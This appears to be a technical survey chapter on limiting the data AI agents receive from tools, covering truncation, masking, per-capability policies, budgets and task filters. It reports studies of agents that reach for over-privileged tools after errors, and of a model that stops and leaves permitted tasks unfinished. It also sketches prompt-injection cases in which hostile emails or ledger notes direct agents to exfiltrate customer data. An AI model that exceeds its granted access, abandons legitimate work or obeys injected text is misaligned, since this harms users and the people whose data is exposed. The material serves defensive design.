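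Truncated output can be more misleading when it is still valid. Half a JSON document gives a model at least some evidence that something is missing, while a valid list of 25 orders looks complete. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) reports a similar problem in 15 tools from ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. In most of the faults, the tool or the code around it returned a valid response with less information than it should have. An agent that treats such a response as sufficient evidence can turn a software limit into a false scientific claim, which the paper calls "silent amplification". The paper's examples illustrate the fault but do not measure how common it is.

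A model may read an empty result as a failure. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends replacing the empty result with a sentence stating that the operation finished and produced no output.

A marker in the returned view can fix silent truncation by giving the total, the amount omitted and a way to continue. For the shop, it might read, "Showing 25 of 2,000 orders; 1,975 omitted. To find an order, search by its number." Vercel's search tool reports the total number of matches when it shows only the first 50, so the agent can tell whether to narrow its search.

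Truncation can still be silent when a component uses markers. In ToolOutputLimits the marker counts towards the cap, and the component omits it when the cap is too small to hold both the marker and some content. When the component has truncated a result and kept no copy, the marker includes advice to run the original tool again for the full output. The same call would presumably hit the same cap, so this advice helps only if the tool accepts a narrower request.

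Some evidence suggests that the wording of a truncation marker matters. Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, examined 600 published runs of coding agents and found truncation markers on 518 of 56,164 tool results. Of these markers, 468 came with advice, such as narrowing the query, and the agent's next action narrowed it 76.9% of the time. After the 50 markers without advice, the next action did so 44.0% of the time. The second group is small, and the markers were not assigned at random, so other differences between the cases may explain part of the gap. The runs also don't show whether the agents recovered what they had missed.

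Agents seem less likely to read on from where a result stopped. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) cites another 2026 study in which agents rarely requested the rest of an overlong response. For application state, a marker that suggests a specific search is better in any case. An agent that follows the shop's marker retrieves one order, while an agent told to fetch the next page receives the details of 25 more customers.

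### Effects on task success

Long tool outputs can make a model perform worse even when they fit in its context. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) merged JSON records into tool responses of 10,000 to 80,000 tokens and asked models questions about them. As the responses grew, the share of exactly correct answers fell by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral-large. Both models are now old, and the gap between them suggests that one model's results are a poor guide to another's.

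Shortening tool results does not necessarily improve an agent's work, because the removed text may contain something the agent needs. The best-known test is in *The Complexity Trap* (2025). Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues ran the coding agent SWE-agent on the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, using three ways of handling its history. The first kept everything. The second, observation masking, kept the agent's reasoning and actions and the ten most recent tool results, but replaced each older result with a short placeholder. The third used a language model to summarise the older turns, 21 at a time.

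| Model | Everything kept | Old results masked | Old turns summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% solved, $1.12 per task | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

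Masking cut the cost by half or more in four of the five set-ups. The success rate rose slightly in three of them, but none of these gains was statistically significant. The only significant change was a loss for Gemini 2.5 Flash in its thinking mode, where the model reasons at more length before it acts. It solved 4 percentage points fewer tasks with masking and 9 points fewer with summaries. Masking can fairly be said to do no harm on average, but it reduced the number of tasks this model solved by a tenth.

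Summarizing cost more than masking in most set-ups, partly because writing the summaries takes extra model calls. It also made some runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop.

The right number of results to keep depends on the coding agent. Performance dropped sharply when the ten-result window was moved from SWE-agent to OpenHands, which needed a window of 58 to match the summaries. OpenHands keeps failed attempts in its history that SWE-agent removes, so ten results probably contained less useful information.

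Unlike an output cap, masking gives the model every result in full and removes it ten turns later. This doesn't keep any data private from the model provider. The experiment shows that coding agents can often do without old results, but not that they can work with less in the first place.

Selecting what to keep may work better than a fixed window. In *HarnessBridge* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a small model passes on, compresses or drops each part of the agent's history. The paper compares this approach with a standard harness, Terminus 2, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 53.9% of the tasks with either harness, but HarnessBridge reduced its average input from 9.41 million tokens to 0.99 million. Claude Opus 4.7's success rate rose from 64.0% to 65.2%, while its average input fell from 0.26 million tokens to 0.19 million. With GPT-5.4-nano, a smaller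 model, the success rate rose from 18.0% to 22.5%.

These figures come from the paper's tables; its text gives a lower baseline for GPT-5.4-nano and so a larger gain. The benchmark is small enough that the improvement for Claude Opus 4.7 amounts to a single task. HarnessBridge's small model shortens results and can also reject the agent's proposed actions, for instance when the agent keeps repeating a check. When the researchers removed either function, success fell on both models they tried, so shorter observations explain only part of the result.

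In a preliminary test in the same paper, Wang and colleagues varied how many recent turns the agent kept in full before compression could begin. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 56.9% of tasks with 10 turns, 61.3% with 50 and 58.0% with 100, while token use roughly doubled from 10 turns to 100. Too little history and too much both seem to have lowered the solve rate, although some of the differences are only a few points and the researchers report no margins of error.

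Cutting a new result before the model receives it is a harsher test, which Sehgal and colleagues ran on their fault-finding agent. They put the crude 6,000-character cut, scaled to smaller recordings, back into a repaired version and kept the model, tools and tasks the same. They ran each version 15 times. The repaired agent named the culprit in 14 runs, using a median of 53 tool calls. With the cut, it named the culprit in all 15 but needed 68 calls. The researchers then reversed the order of the fields so that the cut removed the culprit from every process listing. The agent still succeeded in all 15 runs, but it used 76 calls and 14% more input tokens than the repaired version without the cut.

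Contrary to the researchers' prediction, accuracy did not fall in that last test, because the culprit was the busiest process in the recording and also appeared in other tables the agent made. In a larger recording, the culprit was an unremarkable process that appeared only in the part of the listing that the cut removed. The repaired agent found it in 3 of 6 runs, and the agent with the cut found it in none of 5. These samples are too small to be conclusive, as Sehgal and colleagues acknowledge, but a cap seems mostly to add work when the agent can find the answer another way, and to reduce accuracy when it can't. The shop's agent has no other way to find order 1042 if "get state" is its only tool.

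Extra calls can cancel out the savings from shorter results. In Kumar and Pandey's 600 runs, the number of turns on its own accounted for 84% of the variation in cost between runs (measured on a logarithmic scale), and the average size of a tool result for 4%. Some of the link between turns and cost is automatic, since each turn adds to the bill. The tool results were also small, with medians between 118 and 286 tokens and nine in ten under about 1,260, so a 10,000-character cap (about 2,500 tokens) would rarely have applied. The collection left out runs that hit their turn limit, so it may be missing agents that got stuck on very long output.

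Spilling discards nothing, but it can still lower accuracy. Zhang and colleagues gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions that required running PHREEQC, a geochemistry simulator. The agents received the simulator's report either directly in their context or as a saved file with a table of contents. With the file, accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 for GPT-5.2, but changed by less than a point for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The drop for GPT-5.2 could have been chance, but the model still lost 9.4 points when the researchers kept its simulations fixed and changed only how it received the report.

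This happened because the agents could ask the simulator for a second file containing values of their choice, and the GPT models often read that file instead of the report. The second file showed more digits. In one case, the report gave a pH of 2.751, the correct option, while the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 truncated that value and chose 2.750.

Telling the agents that the report was the authoritative source helped, and it returned GPT-5.2 to the accuracy it had with the pasted report. Telling them how to round did not help. For GPT-5.2, pasting in any report under 100,000 characters and saving only the longer ones to files worked about as well as naming the authoritative source. Developers who save results to files should therefore state in the marker which file to trust, and should paste in results that fit.

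Few studies directly compare cap values. *Harness or Model?* (2026) tested caps of 100,000 and 30,000 bytes on 12 coding tasks and found little difference in cost. An earlier version took this as evidence that truncation didn't matter, but the authors later withdrew the claim because their logs had kept only the first 2,000 characters of each tool result, so they could not tell whether any result had been long enough to reach either cap. Testing a cap requires logging the original length of each result and whether the program cut it.

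## Policies for each capability

Google's limit of 1,500 characters applies to every WebMCP tool. This is too loose for a customer lookup, because three complete orders fit within it when the customer asked about one dispatch date. But an agent reading a server's log would get only 15 lines, at about 100 characters a line, and the error that explains a crash may be hundreds of lines away. A cap of 20,000 characters would suit the log, but it would also let the customer lookup return 50 complete orders.

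A per-capability policy sets rules for one capability, stating which fields, how many records and how much text it may return. The program that runs the tool applies the rules, so they hold whatever the model decides. Many tools may lack such rules. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*, a 2026 audit, checked the public documentation of 4,626 tools that retrieve stored knowledge. For 2,600 of them (56.2%), the documentation described no limits by row, field, user or role, or any other control finer than access to the tool itself. Some of these tools may have controls that their documentation omits.

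### The parts of a policy

The main part of a policy is its list of allowed fields. The program copies only those fields from each record into the returned view, an operation called projection. A record limit sets how many records one call may return, and a size limit sets how much text. A policy needs both, because one record can contain a very long field and a short text can contain many people's details. Masking hides part of a value, for example all but the last four digits of a card number.

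The policy also names the permitted callers. By default, other websites can't use a page's WebMCP tools, but a developer can open a tool to particular sites by listing them when registering the tool. Google advises developers to open a read-only tool only to sites they would share the same data with anyway. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) places the check in a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools. Each tool has a label, such as "payments", which the proxy uses to decide whether an agent may call the tool.

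A permitted caller can still misuse a tool through its arguments. In an example from *ToolFence* (2026), once a tool that sends money is on an approved list, the model can name any recipient. ToolFence therefore sets a rule for each argument, which may fix the value in advance or require it to come from a particular field of an earlier tool's result. The model can choose the value freely only when the argument carries no authority. A separate model call writes these rules from the user's request and the tools' schemas, before any outside text can mislead it.

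A session budget limits how much data the agent may get from the capability over many calls, which a cap on each call does not do. The policy can also state a condition for releasing more data. Without one, the developer has to choose between always returning a customer's address and never returning it.

### A policy for order status

Under one possible policy for the shop's order-status capability, customers use it through the agent on the shop's website, and support staff use it through their own agent.

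| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Arguments | One order number from the model; the program adds the identity of the signed-in person |
| Permitted callers | A customer's agent, for that customer's own orders; a staff member's agent, for any order |
| Allowed fields | Order number, shipping status, dispatch date |
| Record limit | One order per call |
| Size limit | 200 characters; a larger result produces an error |
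| Masking | Asterisks replace the house number and street in any address |
| Budget | Ten lookups a day for a customer; orders of 20 different customers a day for a staff member |
| Releasing more | The masked address, if the store records a failed delivery and the person presses a confirmation button on the shop's page |

A signed-in customer asks whether order 1042 has shipped. The model calls the capability with that number. The program checks that the order belongs to the customer and that enough budget remains, then fetches the complete record of 400 characters. It copies the three allowed fields and leaves the other 17 values out of the model's context. It then checks that the result is under 200 characters and passes about 60 characters to the model.

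Next, the customer asks for all the shop's orders. The capability accepts one order number, so the program rejects a list or an asterisk. The model might then try the numbers one by one, but the program refuses every order that belongs to someone else. It gives the same reply for an order that doesn't exist, since a different reply would reveal which numbers are in use.

Repeated lookups are harder to stop when a staff member's agent makes them, because staff may look up any order and each call is legitimate on its own. If a hostile email tells the agent to check every order from 1 to 2,000, it would collect 120,000 characters covering every customer without a budget. The budget limits it to three values for each of 20 customers, and the program refuses lookups for a 21st.

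The program has to keep this count itself, with one total for each staff member. If it kept a separate count for each conversation, the agent could get another 20 customers by starting a new conversation. The program also has to reserve one of the 20 places before fetching a record. Otherwise, two simultaneous calls could both read a count of 19 and both go through.

### Allowlists and denylists

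The table's list of allowed fields is an allowlist. A denylist would name the 17 fields to remove, and today both would return the same three values. The results would differ once the shop's developer added a 21st field, such as a fraud score. With a denylist, the score would reach the model on the next call because nobody had listed it for removal, while the allowlist would keep it out until someone chose to include it.

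Denylists and allowlists also fail differently when a field is renamed. If "card_number" becomes "payment_card", a denylist that names the old field lets the card number through. If "dispatch_date" becomes "shipped_on", an allowlist that names the old field drops the date, and the agent can't answer questions that depend on it. An allowlist also has to name individual values, because an entry for the whole "customer" object admits anything a developer later adds to it.

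xpander, a commercial platform for building agents, filters each tool's output through an allowlist of fields. The company warns in its documentation that the filter silently drops any field a supplier adds, and advises developers to recheck their lists whenever a supplier announces an update. The filter covers only the remote tools in xpander's catalogue, so a developer's own Python function passes its whole result to the model unless the function trims it.

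Saltzer and Schroeder expected somebody to report a wrongly blocked item, but with an agent the mistake can go unnoticed. In an example from xpander, a developer removes a record's creation date because it seems unnecessary. When a user later asks when a customer joined, the agent guesses. Marking the date as withheld in the output gives the agent a basis for answering that the date is unavailable.

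### Who chooses the fields

The developer can fix which fields each tool returns or let the model select them on each call. Letting the model select can save more tokens, because it can request only the dispatch date when the task requires nothing else. It also handles questions the developer didn't foresee. But a model that has misread the task or read hostile text can request the card number just as easily, and the agents in PrivacyPeek often requested more than they needed.

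The two approaches combine well if the program returns only the fields that are both requested and allowed:

returned fields = requested fields ∩ allowed fields.

The model can request fewer fields than a capability's policy allows, but never more. For example, if it requests the dispatch date and the card number through the order status capability, it receives only the dispatch date.

Fetch Rewards' *Token-Efficient MCP Tool Response Formatting* shows how much developers can reduce token use by fixing which fields a tool returns. The shopping-rewards company's tools returned the same data structures as its ordinary web interface, including internal identifiers, barcodes, and image and link addresses. The new design gives each tool a separate "agent view". The product view has seven fields, such as name, brand and points, and the offer view has four. The web interface keeps its full output.

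| Format of one product with two offers | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Original, with spaces and line breaks for readability | 345 |
| Spaces and line breaks removed | 246 |
| Spaces and line breaks removed, fields pruned | 111 |

Pruning removed 135 of the 246 tokens left after the formatting change, or 55%. The April 2026 measurement covers token counts for one sample and doesn't show whether the agent's answers stayed as good. Fetch Rewards lists the risk that an agent will need a pruned field and plans to check answers by hand. The pruned fields were mostly technical, so the gain was in cost. The same method would remove an address or a payment reference only if the developer judged fields by sensitivity as well as usefulness. The design also proposes letting the agent choose the format of a response, which is a safer choice to leave to a model because it doesn't change which data the model receives.

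### Small answers that add up

Calls that a policy approves individually can still disclose too much in total. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, uses the term "compositional leakage" for disclosure that builds up across steps, sessions or agents. The staff member's 2,000 lookups are the simplest form, since each lookup adds one more customer to the total disclosed.

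Totals can give away an individual's data without ever containing it. Suppose the shop gives its agents a capability that returns the total refunds paid to any group of at least 100 customers. The total for all 2,000 customers is £31,240. The total for everyone outside a certain village is £31,155. If only one customer lives in the village, that customer's refund was £85. In general, if *x*<sub>i</sub> is the refund of customer *i*, then

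(sum of all *x*<sub>i</sub>) − (sum of all *x*<sub>i</sub> except *x*<sub>j</sub>) = *x*<sub>j</sub>.

Both groups are far above the minimum of 100, so a rule about group size doesn't help. The safest remedy is to offer only a few fixed totals, such as refunds by month, with no free choice of group. Even fixed totals can reveal a single refund if they update continuously, because the totals before and after it differ by its amount. The program could instead compare each new group with earlier ones and refuse those that differ by only a few people, but this gets difficult when someone combines three or more totals. Adding a small random error to each total hides the individual, but the program has to limit repeated questions because averaging many answers removes the error.

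It is less clear how quickly disclosure builds up in practice. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) examined 970 runs of systems in which several agents exchange messages, and counted the protected values that an adversary watching the exchange had seen. For one group of channels, the average rose from 0.020 values per run after the first turn to 0.321 after the twentieth. However, 188 of the 311 first-time disclosures (60.5%) came in the second and third turns, and the study found no evidence of sustained accumulation. A budget that took effect only after ten turns would have missed most of these disclosures. A total budget does suit an agent that works through a customer list, because every call discloses someone new.

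### Session budgets and permissions that tighten

The shop's budget counts customers, while *PlanTwin* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts the details revealed about each object and gives more weight to the more identifying ones. The system lets a model on a company's servers plan work over private files without reading them. A program on the user's machine replaces each file with a short description drawn from a fixed vocabulary and tracks how much of the description it has released.

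Releasing a file's type costs 0.5, its role (such as "authentication module") costs 2, and each link to another file costs 3, because a pattern of links can identify a project. If *B* is the amount already spent on a file, Δ the cost of the new details and τ the file's limit, the program releases the details only if

*B* + Δ ≤ τ.

If the limit is 6, the type, the role and one link together use 5.5. The program could still release whether the file is recent, which adds 0.5, but not a second link. Asking again for a detail already released adds nothing to the total. Yu and colleagues present the weights as a practical rule and don't claim that they measure exactly how much an observer could infer.

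They also argue that the size of each capability affects how fast an agent uses up its budget. If a capability does too much, such as processing a whole project, the remote model has little left to plan. If it does too little, such as reading one line of a file, the model has to call it repeatedly and sees more data each time. They recommend a size in between, such as a security audit of one file. The shop's order-status capability is a similar compromise because it answers one common question in one call.

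A budget limits further reading, and permissions can also tighten according to what an agent has already read. Silverlock proposes this for Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, in *The Agent Access Model*. Before a task starts, a template lists everything the agent may do. The program removes whatever the person behind the task isn't allowed to do, and the agent can't have any permissions beyond the remaining ones until the task ends. The Trust Ratchet then removes permissions when the agent reads protected data, and nothing restores them during the task.

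Silverlock illustrates this with an agent that compares a payment company's report with two ledgers each night. For ten minutes, the agent may fetch the report, read the ledgers, open a support case with the payment company and post a summary to the finance team's channel. When the report arrives, the program withholds it from the model and closes the routes to the payment company. It releases the report only after every component that enforces the rules has confirmed the change.

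The agent then finds a hostile note in a ledger telling it to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, but both the tool layer and the network block the attempt. The summary can't include the history either, because it contains only a status and some totals, with no free-text field.

In the shop, a staff member's agent could lose its email tool when it reads a customer's address. The program would have to close the tool before releasing the address, because otherwise the agent could email the address before the tool closed.

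The Agent Access Model is a proposed design, and Silverlock gives no measurements of it. He accepts that broad rules will block harmless work along with attacks. The model doesn't solve the problem of an agent shared by people with different permissions. If the agent summarises a document that only Alice may read and Bob then asks about it, the agent can leak the contents without reading the document again. Silverlock suggests running a separate task for each person or limiting the agent to what everyone may see, but either option makes a shared agent less useful.

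### When a broader capability remains available

A narrow policy protects little if the agent can get the same data through another tool. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents take a broader tool than they need. They built 544 simulated scenarios, each with a task and six tools. Three tools had modest permissions, and three had more than the task required, such as returning more data or skipping an approval. Two language models and human reviewers checked that each of the six could complete the task alone.

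The first call to each narrow tool failed with a temporary error unrelated to permissions, and a second call would have succeeded. The broad tools always worked. The researchers counted the scenarios in which, within five turns, an agent used a broad tool before trying all three narrow ones.

This count is lenient because it leaves out agents that try each narrow tool once and then use a broad one. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran the scenarios on eight models and also counted any use of a broad tool. The table gives their rates for the seven models that both studies tested. Its middle column covers the 99 scenarios where the broad tools exposed more data than the task needed.

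| Model | Broad tool used early (Yang and colleagues) | Same, data-exposure scenarios | Broad tool used at any point (Parkinson and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 54.5% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 49.5% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | 44.4% | not tested |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | 24.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 31.3% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 38.4% | 62.9% |
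| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 17.2% | 87.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 11.1% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 10.1% | 16.0% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% | 14.1% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.0% | 7.9% |

The overall early rates for MiniMax, Grok, Gemini and GLM are weighted averages of the published rates for five types of risk. The two studies' results differ most for Llama-3.1-8B, which in the second study often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. Kimi K2.5 usually tried the narrow tools first but still ended up using a broad one in seven scenarios out of eight, so the lenient count leaves out most of the problem.

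Tool failures caused much of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool early in 53 scenarios. It did so before any narrow tool had failed in only five of them, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Parkinson and colleagues also ran three smaller models without tool failures. In those runs, Qwen3-8B used a broad tool in 8.1% of scenarios, whereas it had used one early in 56.6% when tools failed.

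Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably reduce its early use of broad tools. When Yang and colleagues tested one such method on Qwen2.5-7B, refusals of harmful requests rose from 21.6% to 85.8%, but early use of broad tools also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training the model specifically to avoid early use of broad tools worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%.

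Parkinson and colleagues tried the simpler step of labelling each tool with its level of privilege. For Qwen3.5-397B, the labels cut early use of broad tools from 38.4% to 19.1%, mostly because the model tried more of the narrow tools before using a broad one. The share of scenarios it completed without any broad tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. Labels combined with an instruction to prefer the least privilege raised that share to 51.1%, but the model still used a broad tool in 39.3% of scenarios.

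Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest rates partly because it tends to stop after errors. With the default prompt, it completed only 19.9% of the scenarios, often reporting that it had deliberately not used the more powerful tools. Stopping is safe, but it left tasks unfinished that a retry would have completed.

All of these scenarios were simulations with deliberate failures, so the rates don't predict how often a deployed agent would do the same. But they do show that if the shop kept its general "get state" capability beside the order-status one, an agent could call "get state" when the order-status tool failed briefly, and 2,000 complete orders would enter its context. The order-status policy wouldn't apply to that call. An agent might also call "get state" after a refusal under the policy, though neither study tested refusals. The surest way to prevent this is to remove "get state" from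 the agent's list of tools.

### Withholding broad capabilities until needed

Some tasks need a broad capability; an annual audit, for example, may require access to every order. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a method called risk-aware causal gating, which hides a risky tool until the task requires it and someone has authorised it.

The developer first records what facts each tool needs, what facts it produces, and whether its risk is low, medium or high. A tool above low risk also lists the authorisation it requires. Sending an email, for example, requires a confirmed recipient. Before each step, the program looks for the chain of tools with the lowest score that leads from the known facts to the goal:

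score = number of calls + λ × total risk.

Low, medium and high risk count as 0, 1 and 4, and the developer chooses λ to set how strongly the program avoids risk. The agent sees only the tools for the next step of that chain. If one of them lacks the authorisation it needs, the program hides it and offers a safer tool that can obtain the authorisation, such as one that asks the user to confirm the recipient. If no trusted tool can obtain it, the program keeps the first tool hidden and asks for outside help.

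Iyer and Babu tested this with 100 simulated tools and 240 attacks, in which a retrieved email or file told the agent to call a risky tool. They first used a scripted agent that obeyed the attacker whenever it could see the tool. With every tool visible, all the attacks succeeded. When the program chose the shortest chain of tools and ignored risk, 25% succeeded, and with risk-aware gating none did. In tests with seven hosted models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Amazon's Nova Pro, risk-aware gating also cut the success rate from 25% to zero.

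The models' results match because of the test's design. Iyer and Babu wrote a risky shortcut into a quarter of the tasks, and an agent can't call a tool that the program doesn't offer. The token use and task failures are more informative. With λ at 2, the scripted agent completed every task, and the seven models used 17% more tokens on average than they did without the risk rules. With λ at 0.5, the program kept choosing shortcuts whose tools it then had to hide, and half of the tasks that needed an authorised tool failed.

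The method also depends on where an authorisation comes from. When the researchers let hostile text forge one, attacks again succeeded 25% of the time. The shop's policy therefore releases an address only after the customer presses a button on the page, and a claim in the agent's context that the customer has agreed is not enough.

The published method wouldn't hide "get state", because it rates tools that only read data as low risk. A call to "get state" would score 1, the same as a call to "order status". If the developer rated "get state" as high risk, its score with λ at 2 would be 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, and the program would choose "order status" for a question about one order. "Get state" would appear for the audit once a manager had approved it.

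### Upkeep and failed tasks

Policies for each capability take work because someone has to choose the fields, update the lists when an application changes and deal with tasks that the rules block. A team with hundreds of tools may reasonably prefer a single cap that it can set quickly.

The amount of work depends on how many capabilities and tasks there are, not on how often they are used. Silverlock makes this point about his task templates, since a template written once covers every run of that task. He also proposes using records of past runs to update the templates. If many successful runs never used a permission, the system suggests removing it. If the same refusal keeps coinciding with failed work, the system suggests allowing the action in future tasks. A person decides in both cases, because an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine, and a rarely used permission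 may exist for emergencies.

xpander suggests writing a field list from a real response, starting with very few fields and adding one back when the agent fails without it. This is quick, but it relies on someone noticing the failure, and the agent that guessed a joining date gave no sign of one. A developer can catch more of these by keeping a set of test questions, at least one for each field that users might ask about, and running them after every change to a list.

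Narrow views don't always save tokens. Asthana, DeLuca and Patel (2026), in *Structured State Management for Agentic Data Pipelines*, split the diagnosis of a server fault into five steps and let each step read only the earlier results it had declared. This used 2,716 tokens on average, compared with 904 for a single request containing everything. Both approaches found the right cause in all ten runs. Most of the extra tokens came from making five calls, since an ordinary five-step version used 2,553.

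When Asthana and colleagues made a step fail on purpose, the narrow version repeated that step using 436 tokens, while the single request had to start again, using 904. At that rate, the narrow version would save tokens overall only if a run failed about four times, and only 2 of 100 steps failed naturally. Confidentiality and easier checking are better reasons to split work this way than saving tokens.

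A team can first write policies for the capabilities that return personal data, passwords or access keys, and leave a simple observation cap on those that return public product descriptions. New capabilities should stay unavailable to the agent until someone has written a policy for them. Otherwise, the agent will be able to call the next "get state" function that a developer adds for convenience, with no policy limiting what it returns.

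## Filtering what the agent sees by task

Suppose a notification on a user's screen shows a six-digit login code. The agent needs the code if the user has asked it to finish signing in to a website, but not if the user has asked for a summary of an email. Whoever receives the code may be able to enter the account. A fixed field list can't suit both tasks, because allowing notifications leaks the code during every email task, and blocking them makes the sign-in fail.

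A task filter selects what the agent sees separately for each request. It takes the full observation and the user's task, identifies which parts of the observation the task requires, and builds the agent's view from those parts. The filter therefore has to read the whole observation, including the parts it withholds.

### Contextual integrity

Several of these filters draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in a 2004 law review article. Under this theory, sharing information respects privacy if it fits the norms of the context. A patient can properly share a diagnosis with a doctor, for example, but the doctor would violate those norms by sending it to the patient's employer.

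*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes an information flow by its context, the type of information, the people or systems involved (sender, receiver and subject) and a transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. One such condition is that the receiver promises confidentiality. Task filters usually apply a simpler condition, which is that sensitive information may pass only if the task needs it.

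That choice makes the theory easier to program but leaves some of it out. Suppose a shop employee asks the agent for a neighbour's address out of curiosity. The task needs the address, so a filter that tests only for necessity would release it, even though sharing it breaks the norms of the job. The shop therefore still needs rules about who may ask for an address.

### How MINIM filters a screen

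*MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that operate applications through an accessibility tree. The MINIM program runs on the user's device and receives the tree before a remote model does. For each element, a small neural network predicts a sensitivity score *s*, which doesn't depend on the task, and a necessity score *n*, which does. Both run from 0 to 10. The network uses the element's text, its role (such as button or heading) and its position in the tree.

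A fixed rule then decides what happens to the element:

| Predicted necessity | Predicted sensitivity | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Any | Remove the element |
| 1 or more | 5 or more | Mask it: replace the value with a placeholder but keep the element's role and place |
| 1 or more | Below 5 | Keep it unchanged |

An administrator can change these thresholds without retraining the network. Yu and colleagues tried necessity thresholds from 0 to 10 and chose 1. They found that above about 3, the filter quickly began to remove elements that tasks needed.

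The network learns from elements that already have correct scores. If *ŝ* and *n̂* are its predictions, its penalty for one element is

|*s* − *ŝ*| + *w* |*n* − *n̂*|, where *w* = 1 + (*s*/10)(1 − *n*/10).

The weight *w* can as much as double the penalty for an error in predicted necessity when an element is very sensitive and the task does not need it. A login code, for example, has a sensitivity of 10. Its necessity for an email summary is 0, so *w* is 2, and a network that predicts a necessity of 3 incurs a penalty of 6. The same error on a decorative label with a sensitivity of 0 incurs a penalty of 3.

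Once trained, the network should give the code a necessity score near 0 during the email task, so the rule removes it. During the sign-in, the code should score high on both scales, so the rule masks it. The remote model then receives a placeholder that shows where the code is but not its digits, so it can't type them. A program on the device could fill in the digits once the agent had chosen the right box, much as a password manager does, but Yu and colleagues don't describe such a step. Their illustration departs from the rule by masking an unneeded code during an email reply instead of removing it.

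### What MINIM's scores measure

Yu and colleagues built their dataset from 150 accessibility trees of a shopping site, Reddit and Gmail, and added invented secrets such as login codes, password prompts and chat notifications. They paired the trees with 27 task types to make 5,403 cases, and kept 662 for testing.

The results cover preservation and leakage. Preservation is the share of task-critical elements that survive the filter, with a separate figure for interactive ones such as buttons. To calculate leakage, multiply the sensitivity of each remaining element that the task doesn't need by its length in tokens, add up the results, and divide by the same total for the unfiltered tree.

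| Filter | Elements kept | Critical elements preserved | Critical interactive elements preserved | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random choice | 20% | 22.8% | 23.5% | 19.7% |
| Highest necessity scores | 20% | 94.5% | 97.3% | 20.3% |
| Seven prompted language models | 26–35% | 95.1–96.6% | 98.5–99.6% | 19.4–31.2% |
| MINIM | 12% | 94.9% | 99.3% | 10.1% |

The random filter provides a baseline for the last column. It kept a fifth of the elements and leaked about a fifth of the sensitive material, as expected. A random filter that kept 12% of the elements, as MINIM did, would leak about 12%, so MINIM's 10.1% is not remarkable by itself. But a random filter would not have kept almost all the critical elements within that 12%, as MINIM did.

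Yu and colleagues also compared MINIM with seven open models prompted with a scoring guide to rate each element. The larger the share of elements a model kept, the more it leaked, from Gemma 3N at the lowest to Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the seven, at the highest. MINIM kept fewer elements than any of them and leaked less. However, it had been trained on 4,741 labelled cases, while the other models had only the guide, so the result favours training a small specialist but doesn't show that language models can't do the job.

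Yu and colleagues attribute MINIM's advantage over the necessity-only filter to its use of both scores. But they made the necessity-only filter keep 20% of every tree, and about 86% of the elements in their training data were irrelevant to the task, so it often had to keep irrelevant elements to fill its quota. In a fairer comparison, they changed every "mask" decision in MINIM to "keep", so that it removed elements by necessity alone, with no quota. This version's preservation figures matched MINIM's exactly, and its leakage was 10.14%, against 10.10% for MINIM. Most of the improvement therefore came from dropping the quota, though sensitivity may still have helped during training, through the weight *w*.

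The same test shows that the leakage measure reflects little of what masking does. MINIM masks elements it classifies as necessary, while the measure counts only unnecessary ones, so masking can affect the score only when MINIM has misclassified an element. Even then, the measure counts each masked element as at least six tokens, which is about the length of a short code. Hiding a login code from the provider during a sign-in is a real benefit, but it doesn't change the score.

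The scoring also doesn't penalize masking that prevents an agent from completing a task. Yu and colleagues count a masked element as preserved, and MINIM preserved 100% of critical elements in its group of security tasks. Their task list includes extracting a login code, which an agent can't do if a placeholder has replaced the code. Neither measure covers elements of middling importance. Necessity was labelled 0, 5 or 10, and only 10 counted as critical and only 0 as irrelevant, so a filter could disclose a sensitive element labelled 5 without affecting either figure.

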